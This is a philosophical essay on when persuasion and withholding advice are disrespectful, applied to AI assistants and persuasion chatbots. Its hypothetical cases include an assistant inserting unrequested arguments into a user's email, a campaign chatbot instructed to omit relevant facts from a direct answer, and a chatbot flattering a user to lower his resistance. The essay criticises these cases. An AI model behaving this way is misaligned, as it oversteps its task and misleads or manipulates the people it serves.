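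Classifying the paternalism as epistemic helps show where the interference happens. Peter interferes with how Claire finds out about studying philosophy, but he does not block her application. The label fits his motive less well. He wants Claire to have a good career, and cares about her beliefs because they will decide which career she has. If she reached the right choice through a lucky misunderstanding, he might well be satisfied. Calling the paternalism epistemic also doesn't make it harmless. Even if Alice left Bertha with a truer picture of both options, Bertha could still object that the inquiry was hers to conduct.

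Peter falls short of an ideal, most obviously because he won't listen, but Mitchell and Douglas's conditions for rational persuasion don't require him to. If Claire studies the placement data, sees what they imply and chooses law for that reason, Peter has rationally persuaded her. We could reserve the term "rational persuasion" for better conduct, which would make it innocent by definition, but a father with true statistics would still have to decide whether and when to present them.

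Galley makes a similar objection in more detail. He thinks that each of Tsai's conditions comes in degrees, and that Peter's case persuades us only because Peter meets all three to a high degree. Suppose Peter thinks merely that Claire may have missed one article, mentions it tentatively, and listens to her reply. According to Galley, he still distrusts her a little, still conveys that distrust, and still intervenes, yet he does nothing wrong. If so, the three conditions are not enough to make persuasion objectionable. The fault in the original case lay in the amount of evidence, the timing, the tone and the refusal to listen, which are all separate from giving reasons.

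Galley's argument depends on his claim that any attempt to persuade involves at least a little distrust of the listener. He reasons that a persuader who trusted her completely would see no need to step in. But people miss things for many reasons that do not reflect on their abilities. Someone who tells a driver that the bridge is closed need not doubt her driving or her judgement. Tsai's first condition is that the persuader distrusts the listener's capacity to gather and weigh evidence, and a father who thinks his daughter hasn't seen one article does not obviously distrust her capacity to do so. The milder Peter may be innocent because he doesn't meet Tsai's conditions, and if so, he is not a counterexample to them.

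Galley is right that the problem is how and when the reasons are given, and who gives them. Tsai, Mitchell and Douglas could all accept that. A persuader cannot avoid these factors by pointing out that they are extraneous, because every reason is given by someone at some time.

### Saying nothing

Galley argues that keeping quiet, like offering reasons, can be insulting. In one example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, stops at a diner and talks to Rebecca, a pregnant waitress. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes that the government has falsified the science. David is eager to show her the evidence from his lecture, but he decides that she is incapable of weighing it and says nothing.

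Galley thinks David treats Rebecca paternalistically because he avoids persuading her out of distrust in her capacity to engage with his reasons, and assumes that he judges her competence better than she does. Galley borrows from Seana Shiffrin the idea that an omission can be paternalistic. In one of her examples, a person refuses to help a friend with carpentry because he thinks the friend should learn to manage alone. This would not be paternalistic if he explained his reason and the friend agreed, but simply refusing puts his judgement in place of the friend's. Galley also uses P. F. Strawson's idea of the objective attitude, in which we treat a person as something to manage rather than someone to reason with. Galley thinks David should assume that Rebecca has made an error, perhaps by relying on bad sources, rather than that she is incapable of seeing it.

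The word "paternalism" fits David badly because he isn't keeping quiet for Rebecca's good, as the definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* requires. But Galley, following Shiffrin, says that paternalism need not aim at the other person's welfare. Either way, David has dismissed Rebecca after a few minutes' conversation, and it would be odd to call that respect for her autonomy.

David still doesn't have to argue. Galley's obligation is prima facie, and it forbids only silence that comes from distrust. David may keep quiet because six tables are waiting for Rebecca, because he is tired, or because he thinks a customer shouldn't lecture a waitress at work. Someone who knows too little to make the case may also decline. Nor does the obligation entitle anyone to keep arguing after the other person has said no.

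Tsai and Galley can therefore both be right. David would insult Rebecca by lecturing her as if she were a child, but he also insults her by deciding that she is beyond reason. He could avoid both insults by asking whether she would like to hear what he knows. He also has a better claim to raise the matter than Alice has with Bertha, because the vaccines are for a child, whose health is not only Rebecca's concern.

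### When a user asks

Someone who asks an AI assistant for arguments has usually given it standing to offer them. Suppose Bertha tells an assistant that she is eight weeks pregnant, has read a good deal, and wants the strongest case for each option. If the assistant provides these arguments, it does what she asked at a time she chose. If it refuses because it assumes she couldn't cope with the answer, its developer treats her much as David treated Rebecca. *SIGMA* (2026) includes sample rules for an assistant that describe such withholding as disrespectful and usually mistaken.

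However, if Bertha asks how many weeks she has left to decide, a reply that includes five reasons to continue the pregnancy goes well beyond her request. Asking for considerations is also different from asking for a verdict. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, includes a category for directive advice that bypasses the user's own judgement, particularly where values are at stake, such as "You should definitely leave this relationship". This instruction is hardly rational persuasion, because it contains no reasons. Adding three good reasons would make it rational persuasion, but the user might still have wanted only the reasons.

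Respecting a request for advice does not require telling people what they hope to hear. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants who wanted advice on dilemmas preferred an AI advisor that reasoned from the participants' values but recommended a different decision from the one those values favoured. The paper suggests that people may seek advice partly to consider alternatives. This is evidence against the idea that disagreement is itself an intrusion, but Bertha, who had not come for advice as the participants had, might react differently to the same text.

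Making an assistant hold back more often cannot solve the problem either. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that people who considered themselves experts stayed willing to engage with an AI system over time when it gave advice selectively. People who did not see themselves as experts became less engaged when the system gave no advice. Engagement is a poor measure of respect, since people can feel insulted and keep using a system. But the result suggests that when an assistant holds back, some users will take this as room to think and others will be left without help they were counting on.

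### When nobody asked

Now suppose Bertha has decided, and asks an assistant to tidy up an email confirming her appointment. The assistant corrects the grammar and adds a paragraph of true reasons to wait. This is like Alice's late advice, except that the assistant is even less close to Bertha than Alice is. Most people would find it outrageous, even if the arguments were better.

The example is plausible because developers are building assistants that try to work out what users need before they ask. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motivations from their everyday computer use and acts on them. The paper acknowledges the danger of paternalism and notes that AI outputs often use authoritative phrasing that masks subjective judgements. It also warns that users may be uncomfortable with how much the system can perceive about them, especially when its insights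 sound critical. One remedy it proposes is to let users edit the system's suggestions or supply the initial idea.

Such a system might have more information about Bertha than her friends do. If information alone gave someone standing to advise her unasked, the system would have as good a claim as they do. Tsai's argument about relationships gives a reason to think it doesn't. Bertha's friends learned about her fears because she confided in them, and they have confided in her. Like the stranger with the thick file, a system that inferred the same fears from her searches has no such relationship with her.

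There are exceptions, as there are for people. If a user asks for a marathon training plan and mentions that she gets chest pains on hills, the assistant should urge her to see a doctor first. The matter is urgent, she may not know what the symptom can mean, and the advice leaves her free to run the marathon. None of these reasons applies to Bertha's appointment, which she has already thought about for three weeks.

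### Steering people towards a goal

Some assistants start with a goal for their users. Suppose an employer gives its staff a budgeting assistant and instructs it to bring up sound reasons for saving more whenever someone mentions a purchase. The reasons are all true and concern that person's own money.

Whether a reminder is disrespectful depends partly on who chose the goal. Tsai distinguishes distrust of a person's judgement, her capacity to see what is good for her, from distrust of her will, her capacity to act on it. An employee who sets her own target of saving two hundred pounds a month and asks for reminders has admitted that her will is weak. If the assistant mentions the target when she is about to buy a coat, it helps her act on a judgement she has already made. If her employer chose the target, the assistant challenges her judgement by giving the same reminder. She may have good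 reasons to save nothing this year, such as a sick parent, that the employer never asked about.

Tsai thinks that people generally react differently to paternalism from institutions than to paternalism from individuals. A husband who tells his wife to save more may start a quarrel, but an official who says that Americans should save more insults nobody in particular. When institutions are paternalistic, people mostly object to limits on their choices, and an assistant that only gives reasons imposes none. In *Paternalism at a Distance*, Turner (2024) argues that the distance between state and citizen gives state paternalism an advantage over paternalism between individuals. He thinks a state does not diminish people's moral status by acting on a justified low estimate of their capacities, and does not disrespect them by not tailoring its paternalism to detailed information about each person.

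The budgeting assistant loses much of this advantage. The employer's instruction is as general as a public health campaign, but the assistant talks to the employee about the coat she wants and her own bank balance, at the moment she wants to buy. A poster in the canteen with the same arguments would be less useful to her but also less insulting. If the employer wants people to save because it earns a commission on the savings plan, the complaint is that it is using her for its own ends, even if the plan suits her, and no longer that it is being paternalistic.

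### Who can distrust, and who can lack standing

Tsai's first condition concerns a motive, and it isn't clear that an assistant has any. But it can still produce a sentence that conveys distrust. A printed sign in a staff toilet reminding surgeons to wash their hands has no motive, but the surgeons may reasonably suspect that the person who put it up distrusts them. Similarly, the employee can take the reminder about her coat as evidence of what her employer thinks of its staff.

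*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that language models cannot bear normative standing, whatever their capacities. People confer standing on one another within practices in which they keep track of each other's commitments. In these practices, people assess a language model's outputs, but the model does not assess anything itself. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) reaches a similar practical conclusion about public administration. It denies that AI systems are moral agents, partly because someone can quickly replace or delete any memory that might make them averse to repeating a wrong. It says that bureaucracies must therefore place them within complete networks of human moral agency.

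*Artificial Persons* (2026) leaves more room for machines. It argues that AI systems could in principle meet the conditions for personhood, and that we can see this without settling whether they are sentient. A future system that met those conditions might be able to insult Bertha in its own right. But personhood would not be enough to give it standing to advise her, since Alice is a person and lacks that standing.

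Here it makes more sense to ask whether the AI's deployer has standing than whether the AI does. A library book has no standing either, and nobody minds, because the reader chose to open it. But whoever arranges for arguments to reach people who have not asked for them needs standing to address those people. A clinic that Bertha has chosen may have its AI assistant explain the risks of each option, but her bank may not, even if it uses the same model and would give her the same explanation.

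A general-purpose assistant is a harder case. Its developer has never heard of Bertha and may have a high opinion of its users, so if a paragraph about waiting appears in her email, perhaps nobody has distrusted her. The paragraph still intrudes, because it reopens a question she had closed, whether or not anyone meant it to. A careful developer might have the assistant first ask whether she wants to discuss the decision or only the email, although even that question would suggest that the decision was still open.

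## Arguing against beliefs people hold for personal reasons

A referendum is every voter's business, so neighbours usually have standing to argue about it. Colin Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, thinks that trying to change a fellow citizen's political beliefs is still disrespectful in most cases, unless something defeats the presumption against it. His objection depends on what the belief does for the person who holds it, whereas Tsai's depended on the persuader's distrust of the listener.

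Suppose the voter's neighbour Frank, a retired van driver, believes that the driving charge would not improve the city's air. He and most of his friends belong to a motoring club that campaigns against the charge. He reads the club's newsletter, discusses the subject with people who agree with him, and has never looked up the readings from the air monitor on his street. He explains the figures to the other members. Maya, who lives across the road and supports the charge, wants to change his mind.

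### Two assumptions about political beliefs

Marshall's argument covers beliefs with two features. One is "commanding personal value", which a belief has if the person maintains it largely for personal reasons that have no bearing on whether it is true. These must be reasons for keeping the belief, not just causes of it. The pleasant sound of a candidate's name may cause people to think she is qualified, but it gives them no reason to think so. Frank does have a reason to keep his belief, because he would miss his friends if he gave it up. Marshall takes the idea from Dan Kahan, who points out that an ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate but may seriously harm her standing with the people she depends on if they disagree with it.

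The second feature is a connection to "epistemic esteem". Frank or the people around him take his holding the belief as a sign that he is good at finding and weighing evidence. One rough measure is how much someone would mind being told that he doesn't know what he is talking about. Marshall, a Kant scholar, would mind this much more in a conversation about Kant than in one about baking.

After forming a belief, a person maintains it partly by choosing what to pay attention to, which implications to work out and whose company to keep. Frank may have formed his view from a respectable newspaper article and still maintain it for the sake of the club.

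Marshall does not claim to have proved that most political beliefs are like Frank's. He cites a large replication of Kahan's finding that social identity affects how people evaluate evidence, but warns against relying too heavily on social psychology. He knows of no direct study of the connection to esteem, and the closest evidence he offers is a survey in which American liberals and conservatives thought their opponents more unintelligent than immoral. His argument applies to some disputes about religion but not to calm discussions of legislative procedure.

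### Maya's three options

Maya can ignore Frank's personal reasons, talk about them openly, or take them into account without saying so. Marshall argues that each option is disrespectful in its own way.

If Maya ignores them, she brings Frank a year's readings from the monitor and explains what they show. This treats him as someone who can follow evidence. But Marshall thinks we also owe respect to people's agency, which for him includes anything they do with an aim, even in their heads. Frank aims to keep his friends, which is permissible, and maintaining his belief is one way he does it. Maya is insensitive because she pays no attention to this. Marshall compares replying that Frank could find other friends to throwing away the cardamom someone was about to put in his soup because the soup could be tasty without it.

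The comparison is a little unfair to Maya, because the cook has lost his cardamom, whereas Frank can put the readings away without looking at them. Marshall could answer that if Frank looks at them and finds them convincing, he can't choose to keep his old belief. That is true, but it seems to show only that Maya should consider Frank's position at the club, and it is a weak reason not to show him the readings.

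Suppose, then, that she brings up the club and tells Frank he believes the charge won't work because his friends believe it. This may well be accurate, but it attacks the thing he takes pride in, and it is worse if another member is in the room. Marshall calls this incivility, a label he takes from Regina Rini's work. It is like telling a man who is pleased with his outdated suit that he wears it only because he is cheap.

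Maya might soften the remark by admitting that her own friends all cycle and that she is no different. Marshall thinks this creates another dilemma. If she means it, she has admitted that she holds her belief mainly for reasons other than evidence, and it is hard to see how she can argue for it in good faith. If she doesn't mean it, she is deceiving him. But Maya could instead say that her friends made the charge easy to believe in and that she checked the readings for that very reason. The remark would probably still sting, but less than before.

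Maya's last option is to say nothing about the club and plan around it. She praises Frank's skill with numbers, listens to his complaints without disagreeing, and lets slip that another member is voting yes. This may be the kindest and most effective approach. Marshall considers it manipulative because it misleads Frank about what Maya is doing, and because she treats him as a psychological subject to work on when she should treat him as a fellow reasoner. He thinks these two features together are enough for objectionable manipulation, other things being equal.

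Marshall's real example is the canvassing that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied. Canvassers ask voters to remember a time when someone judged them for being different, or tell them the story of a transgender person or an undocumented immigrant. They avoid showing disapproval. Conversations of about ten minutes changed opinions by several percentage points for several months. The canvassers seem open-minded, but their task is to change the voter's mind, and they don't mention that they were trained in how stories lower people's resistance. Galley, whose dissertation Marshall supervised, has a similar worry about people who try to win someone's trust before presenting their arguments.

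This is the least convincing part of the trilemma, because Maya can consider Frank's friendships without misleading him. She could speak to him alone, so that he doesn't have to answer in front of the club, and tell him why if he asks. Marshall doubts that anyone can ease a person's social worries without knowingly making her own message more persuasive. He may be right, but Maya doesn't deceive Frank just by knowing that her tact helps to persuade him, and he can weigh the readings better if he isn't afraid of losing face. Marshall allows a teacher to create a friendly atmosphere as long as she does not use it to produce particular beliefs. In a newspaper essay, *Why is persuasion so hard, even when you have facts on your side?*, he even recommends recognising other people's need for self-respect, partly because it helps to persuade them. It seems fairer to conclude that tactful persuasion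 can easily become manipulative than that it always is.

### What could defeat the presumption

Marshall calls persuasion prima facie disrespectful, meaning that it has features that make it disrespectful unless something defeats them. Some defeating considerations undercut the disrespect, leaving little or none. Others only outweigh it and leave a "moral remainder", so the persuader may owe an apology and the listener may reasonably resent what happened. When the disrespect is only outweighed, it works like the pro tanto wrongs that Mitchell and Douglas describe.

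Consent most clearly undercuts the complaint against persuasion. If Frank knows what he stands to lose and asks Maya to do her best to change his mind, he can hardly complain when she tries. Marshall imagines a man at a public booth with a sign that says the moon landing was a hoax and invites people to change his mind. Yet even he has not agreed to everything. A skilled persuader who refuted his whole view of the world while he was visibly breaking down would be insensitive. People often consent to an argument without realising what depends on the belief they are about to defend.

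Arguing may also not be disrespectful if the listener's aim, such as having power over others, deserves no respect. Frankness about someone's motives can be acceptable between close friends. A speaker whom the listener has treated with contempt may owe him less consideration.

Harm to others is harder to assess. Frank's vote affects the air his neighbours breathe. Marshall replies that political beliefs do harm mostly through votes, and that there is a strong presumption against interfering with people's voting. But that presumption is mainly against bribes and threats. It hardly applies to argument, which voters expect before a referendum and many of them want.

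Marshall nevertheless calls himself "pro-persuasion". He finds it hard to see how anyone could overcome the climate crisis or racial injustice without changing minds, and he rejects the slogan that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. He opposes the self-righteousness of persuaders who think they have nothing to apologise for because they are sincere and have good evidence. Refusing to argue isn't always respectful either, because it can be a way of coddling people.

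Marshall suggests some gentler methods. Maya could try to convince Frank only that there are some reasons to expect cleaner air. Or she could talk to him out of curiosity, with no plan to change his mind. Marshall's example is the blues musician Daryl Davis, who approached the Ku Klux Klan leader Roger Kelly because he wanted to understand him. Kelly left the Klan after years of conversation. Marshall does not expect people affected by racism every day to spend that much time on it.

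An apology for showing Frank accurate readings still seems excessive. If Maya persuades him, she may owe him some patience and perhaps some company, much as she would after bringing a friend bad news.

### Talking to people who believe in conspiracy theories

One might expect evidence to have little effect on beliefs that people hold mainly for personal reasons. Psychologists have often said this about belief in conspiracy theories, which they explain by needs such as control, certainty and belonging. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they did not address each believer's own evidence.

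American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. The language model GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with the model, which had instructions to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. The control group talked to it about something unrelated. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations averaged about eight minutes.

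In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change in belief since just after the conversation. The model's reasons were also mostly sound, at least in that they were true. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of its claims true and none false.

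These figures come from the original article, which needed correcting. In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the article described them and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers, rather than the 2,190 given in the original abstract, and the average reduction is still about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch for its article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

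Later experiments suggest that the effect comes mostly from the evidence itself. *Just the facts* varied key features of the conversation across eight versions with 1,297 participants, and the effect persisted after most of the changes. The ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, reports that short AI dialogues also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. These beliefs are a harder test than theories about aliens because they can be closely connected to religious, ethnic or ideological identity.

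New Atlas's *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two more experiments, with 1,514 adults who held conspiracy beliefs about the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Talking to a chatbot reduced these beliefs too, but the beliefs were only days or weeks old, so nobody had spent years building friendships around them.

### Does this count against Marshall?

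The immediate drop in belief does not contradict Marshall, who says that people might form and update their beliefs purely on evidence and still maintain them for personal reasons. Frank might accept the readings when Maya shows him them. But on Marshall's view, Frank would not have looked them up himself, and the club would go on influencing what he reads and whom he asks.

The result after two months is harder to explain if people held these beliefs mainly for personal reasons. Two months is long enough for people to return to their usual websites and friends, so we would expect at least some of the old belief to return too. On average, it did not. This is evidence that the beliefs in the experiment depended less on personal reasons than many psychologists had assumed.

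This evidence is not decisive, because most participants still believed their theory after the conversation. In the first experiment, only 27.4 per cent of the treatment group fell below the midpoint of the scale. Costello and colleagues also found a smaller effect among people who considered the theory important to their view of the world. Among those who rated it most important, the reduction was about 6 points, with a margin of error running from almost nothing to 11. The smaller effect is roughly what Marshall would predict. In the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton said that the needs behind such beliefs remain, and compared a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves people hungry.

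Marshall's assumption could explain any result. One could say that people updated on evidence if their belief fell, and that they held it for personal reasons if it didn't. A better test would follow participants afterwards to see whether they read different things, avoid certain friends, or return to the old belief sooner when those friends learn that they have changed their minds. New Atlas mentions that one conversation may have made people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about later events, which could be a first sign of such a change.

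Even a large and lasting effect would not settle the moral question. If the people who changed their minds had few personal reasons for their beliefs, Marshall's objection would not apply to them. But if they changed their minds despite strong personal reasons, the objection would become more serious. Frank, for example, would have lost something that mattered to him because Maya's evidence was so good. Belief ratings alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, because they do not measure what people lost by changing their minds.

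### Being wrong in front of a machine

Suppose Frank talks to the yes campaign's chatbot at home. Nobody from the club would see him concede a point, and Maya could not remind him of it later. This might make it easier for him to change his mind.

The evidence so far does not suggest that people are more willing to change their minds when they know they are talking to a machine, which they should be if the machine itself made this easier. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the effect does not depend on people knowing they are talking to an AI. An earlier version of the study, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, gives the sample as 955 people, some of whom held other kinds of unsupported beliefs. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite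 being perceived as AI* (2026) compared an AI label, a human label and a control group. To make the human label believable, the researchers delayed the summary of each participant's belief. As the title indicates, they concluded that the chatbot reduced these beliefs even though being perceived as an AI made it less persuasive.

These experiments varied who people thought they were talking to, but not how private the conversation was. Participants who thought they were talking to a human expert were still typing to a stranger their friends would never meet. So the results don't show whether Frank would find it easier to concede at his kitchen table than at the club.

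People don't always see a chatbot as neutral, either. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions by arguing for the consensus among academic economists, and it persuaded them less when they perceived it as politically biased. Frank would know that the chatbot belonged to the yes campaign, and conceding to it might feel much like conceding to Maya.

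Some people also defend themselves against a machine as they would against a person. Using conversations from the 2024 experiment, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) report in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that resistance was central among the participants most invested in their theories. Some of them treated the chatbot as gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues see this as attributing human weaknesses to the machine. The participant may also be protecting their epistemic esteem by claiming to be the shrewder judge.

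Even if privacy makes Frank more comfortable, it removes only part of what Marshall objects to. If the chatbot tells Frank that he is repeating what his friends think, nobody else hears it, so his reputation at the club is safe. Privacy therefore removes that part of the incivility itself, as well as the discomfort it would have caused. But Frank may still feel foolish, and the campaign has still presumed to explain his motives to him.

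Privacy does less to reduce the insensitivity. It helps that Frank can now choose when to tell his friends, but he still has to either tell them or pretend to agree with them every Saturday. A comfortable conversation can also make manipulation easier. If the campaign has the chatbot praise Frank's grasp of statistics to lower his resistance, it is doing what Maya did with her compliments, and he is even less likely to notice. The campaign could avoid this by having the chatbot say at the start that it is trying to change his mind, and then show him the readings without the compliments.

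## Choosing which true reasons to give

Maya showed Frank a year's readings from the air monitor on his street. Suppose the city has nine other monitors, and she left them out because most of them record clean air. Every figure on her sheet is correct, and each is some evidence that the city has an air pollution problem, but Frank will think the problem is worse than it is. Anyone who gives reasons has to choose among them, and the choice can mislead even a listener who reasons well about everything they hear.

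### A closed shop and a tailored speech

Mitchell and Douglas give a simple example. Charles wants to know whether the shop round the corner is open. Daphne has just walked past and seen that it is unexpectedly closed. For her own reasons she wants him to think it is open, but her conscience does not let her lie. So she tells him that the shop normally opens at this hour, that the sign in its window says so, that it is a weekday, and that none of the regular customers he has talked to today mentioned a closure. Charles concludes that the shop is open.

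Charles has not reasoned badly, because on almost any other day someone who knew only these four facts would be right to expect the shop to be open. But Daphne is keeping from him the one observation that outweighs the rest. Mitchell and Douglas think she meets all four of their conditions for rational persuasion and still wrongs him. She gives him a false belief and probably wastes his time. On some views she also makes his trip to the shop less autonomous, because acting autonomously requires a roughly accurate picture of the situation.

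Daphne deceives Charles using only true and relevant evidence, so a persuader can't prove they are honest by pointing out that everything they said was true. Daphne's case is easy to judge because she knows her conclusion is false, whereas most campaigners believe theirs.

Claudia Mills, whom Mitchell and Douglas quote, describes a politician who may well believe everything he says. In a blue-collar neighbourhood hit by recession, he talks about creating jobs and does not tell the conservative voters there that he supports gay rights. He says that at a rally with a gay and lesbian lobbying group, where he leaves out his plan to cut government spending on AIDS research. He will announce the cuts to a group that campaigns against the deficit. Mills finds this acceptable because no politician can cover every policy at every event, so he may reasonably concentrate on what each audience considers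 most important.

Mitchell and Douglas reply that Mills picks his topics to win votes. Gay rights may matter to the conservative voters as much as jobs do, and the lobbying group may think medical research just as important as gay rights. Since both audiences expect him to cover what matters to them, they may infer that he has nothing important to say on these subjects. We can test Mills's excuse by asking what he would have said if his policy had been popular in that room. If he was really short of time, he would have left out AIDS research even if he had been planning to double the budget, which is hard to believe.

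Gorin's candidate Green argued well for popular policies she did not care about, and she also played down what she most wanted to do in office. Mitchell and Douglas summarise a version in which the politician does not play down any of his plans. He finds out what the electorate wants, argues for it, and keeps all his promises because he hopes for a second term. His voters know the whole programme and get what they voted for. They are missing a truth about him, which matters mainly because they are also choosing who will decide the questions that nobody raised during the campaign. They have a real complaint, but a smaller one than the lobbying group, which did not hear about the policy that would affect it most.

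### Rational manipulation

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers persuaders who are sincere about their conclusion and selective about the evidence. Anna and Bob are discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She thinks he would be mistaken to draw that conclusion from them, so she avoids mentioning them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, which he defines by five conditions:

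1. the persuader aims to convince the listener of a thesis;
2. she holds the thesis to be true and rationally justifiable;
3. she knows of some correct information that she suspects the listener might take as important evidence against it;
4. she deliberately leaves this information out, because she is concerned that it could mislead him into rejecting the thesis;
5. the listener has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

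The second condition excludes Daphne. The fourth excludes someone who leaves out a fact only because she thinks it is a red herring and wants a good discussion. Anna doesn't have to search her memory for everything that might trouble Bob, and she may start with the points she finds most telling. Lack of time is a good excuse for leaving something out of a short exchange, but a poor one in a long conversation. If she puts the awkward fact in small print so that he will overlook it, she has still suppressed it.

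Breakey thinks Anna fails to respect Bob's autonomy in several ways. Bob agreed to a discussion, but presumably not to one in which she would withhold facts she knew he would find relevant. She cannot ask him to agree to this, because the method stops working once he knows about it. She also substitutes her judgement for his without telling him, and any decision he bases on the resulting belief is less his own. Breakey adds that the belief will be fragile. When Bob hears the withheld facts from somebody else, he will have no answer to them and less reason to trust Anna. This is probably the most effective point against her, because it should worry her even if she cares only about Bob believing the truth.

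Anna could reply that the truth about an important subject matters more than a complete discussion. Breakey discusses a similar argument about climate science by Stephen John, who holds that laypeople have an idealised picture of how scientists work, so openness about ordinary scientific practice can lead them to distrust sound results. Breakey objects that withholding such facts treats people's beliefs as tools, and that those who manage other people's evidence tend to overrate their own judgement. He allows that rare emergencies might justify withholding them. In ordinary cases, Anna would do better to tell Bob the facts and explain why she thinks they don't matter, which would also test her own position.

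The fifth condition makes the listener's expectations decisive. Judges tell jurors that the rules keep certain evidence from them, and nobody expects a car salesman to list the merits of rival cars. Breakey puts politicians in the same group, which suggests that Mills's politician is innocent by Breakey's standard, though not by Mitchell and Douglas's. Voters know that a candidate will praise his own policies and say little about their weaknesses, but they may not expect him to keep quiet at a group's own rally about a cut that affects its members.

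The yes campaign's chatbot raises the same problem. It told the voter that her disabled brother would be exempt from the driving charge. Suppose this is true, but he must apply for a permit every year and the first one may take four months. The campaign believes the permits will work well and that mentioning them would frighten people needlessly, so it told the chatbot to leave them out. The campaign's logo at the top of the page gives the voter some warning, but she asked directly about her brother and received what sounded like a full answer. An advocate's role may excuse him from raising a weakness nobody has asked about, but it is a much weaker excuse for answering only half of a question.

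If the chatbot left out the permit without any such instruction, and nobody at the campaign had thought about it, Breakey's third and fourth conditions would not apply to the campaign, but the voter would be just as badly informed. Her complaint would be that the campaign had been careless, and it would be stronger if the campaign read the transcripts and changed nothing.

### What three true reasons are worth

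A calculation shows how far selecting reasons can shift the beliefs of someone who weighs every reason correctly. Suppose ten independent considerations bear on whether the charge would make the city better off. Five double the odds that it would, and five halve them. The voter starts at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1.

The campaign tells her three of the favourable considerations. Her odds become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of about 89 per cent. If she had heard all ten, the five doublings and five halvings would have cancelled out, and her probability would have stayed at 50 per cent. An equally truthful "No" campaign could have lowered it to about 11 per cent by telling her three of the unfavourable considerations.

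She should react differently if she knows how the campaign chose its considerations. If it would have found three favourable ones whether or not the claim was true, the fact that it found them is not evidence either way, and she should stay at 50 per cent. Her knowledge of the selection is an undercutting defeater, meaning it removes the support the evidence gave the conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false.

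Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, gives a version with coins in Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. A coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both are equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. What the listener should conclude depends on the rule the speaker was following:

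| How the speaker chose what to report | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked those three flips in advance and would have reported them either way | 89% |
| Reports three heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head | 6% |

The speaker says the same words each time. The last figure is so low because a speaker who reports every head and mentions only three must have seen seven tails. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* uses similar reasoning to explain why people sometimes become more confident after hearing an argument against their view. If they assume that a critic would use his best evidence, a weak argument suggests that he had nothing better.

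The middle figure is above 50 per cent because a coin that favours tails will fail to produce three heads in about 30 per cent of such trials, and the speaker would then have had to report something else. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* makes this point about hired advocates in general. Someone with ordinary resources can't argue convincingly for every false claim, so a convincing argument is some evidence for the claim. *The Bottom Line* stresses that if an arguer writes his conclusion at the foot of the page before he looks for reasons, the reasons he then adds above it can't make the conclusion any more likely to match the truth. These views are compatible. We may learn nothing about whether a conclusion is true from the fact that he chose it, but still learn a little from the quality of the reasons he could find.

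How much we can learn from a speaker's true reasons depends on how hard they were to find. If the speaker had flipped the coin thirty times, he would almost always have had three heads to report, and a listener who knew his rule would stay within a fraction of a percentage point of 50 per cent. An AI system that can search far more of what people have written puts a campaign in a similar position. As the system gets better at finding true reasons for any conclusion, a listener should infer less from the fact that it found some.

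A listener can also take this too far, and Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as selected. Frank explains the motoring club's figures to the other members, so he already knows the best case against the charge, and Maya's selection hides little from him. He still has to deal with the readings. The voter has more reason for caution because she is new to the subject and has heard only one side.

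### A prosecutor who hides nothing

The misled listeners discussed so far did not know that the persuader was being selective. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows that choosing the evidence can also influence a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly what the persuader is doing.

In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30 per cent. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to call, what forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result.

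Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. With one that always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor does best with something in between. He chooses an investigation that always gives an incriminating result when the defendant is guilty, and gives the same result in three cases out of seven when the defendant is innocent. Among a hundred defendants, it works out as follows:

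- All 30 guilty defendants receive an incriminating result.
- Of the 70 innocent defendants, 30 receive an incriminating result and the investigation clears the other 40.
- Of the 60 incriminating results, exactly half concern guilty people, so the judge puts the probability of guilt at 50 per cent and convicts.

She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty.

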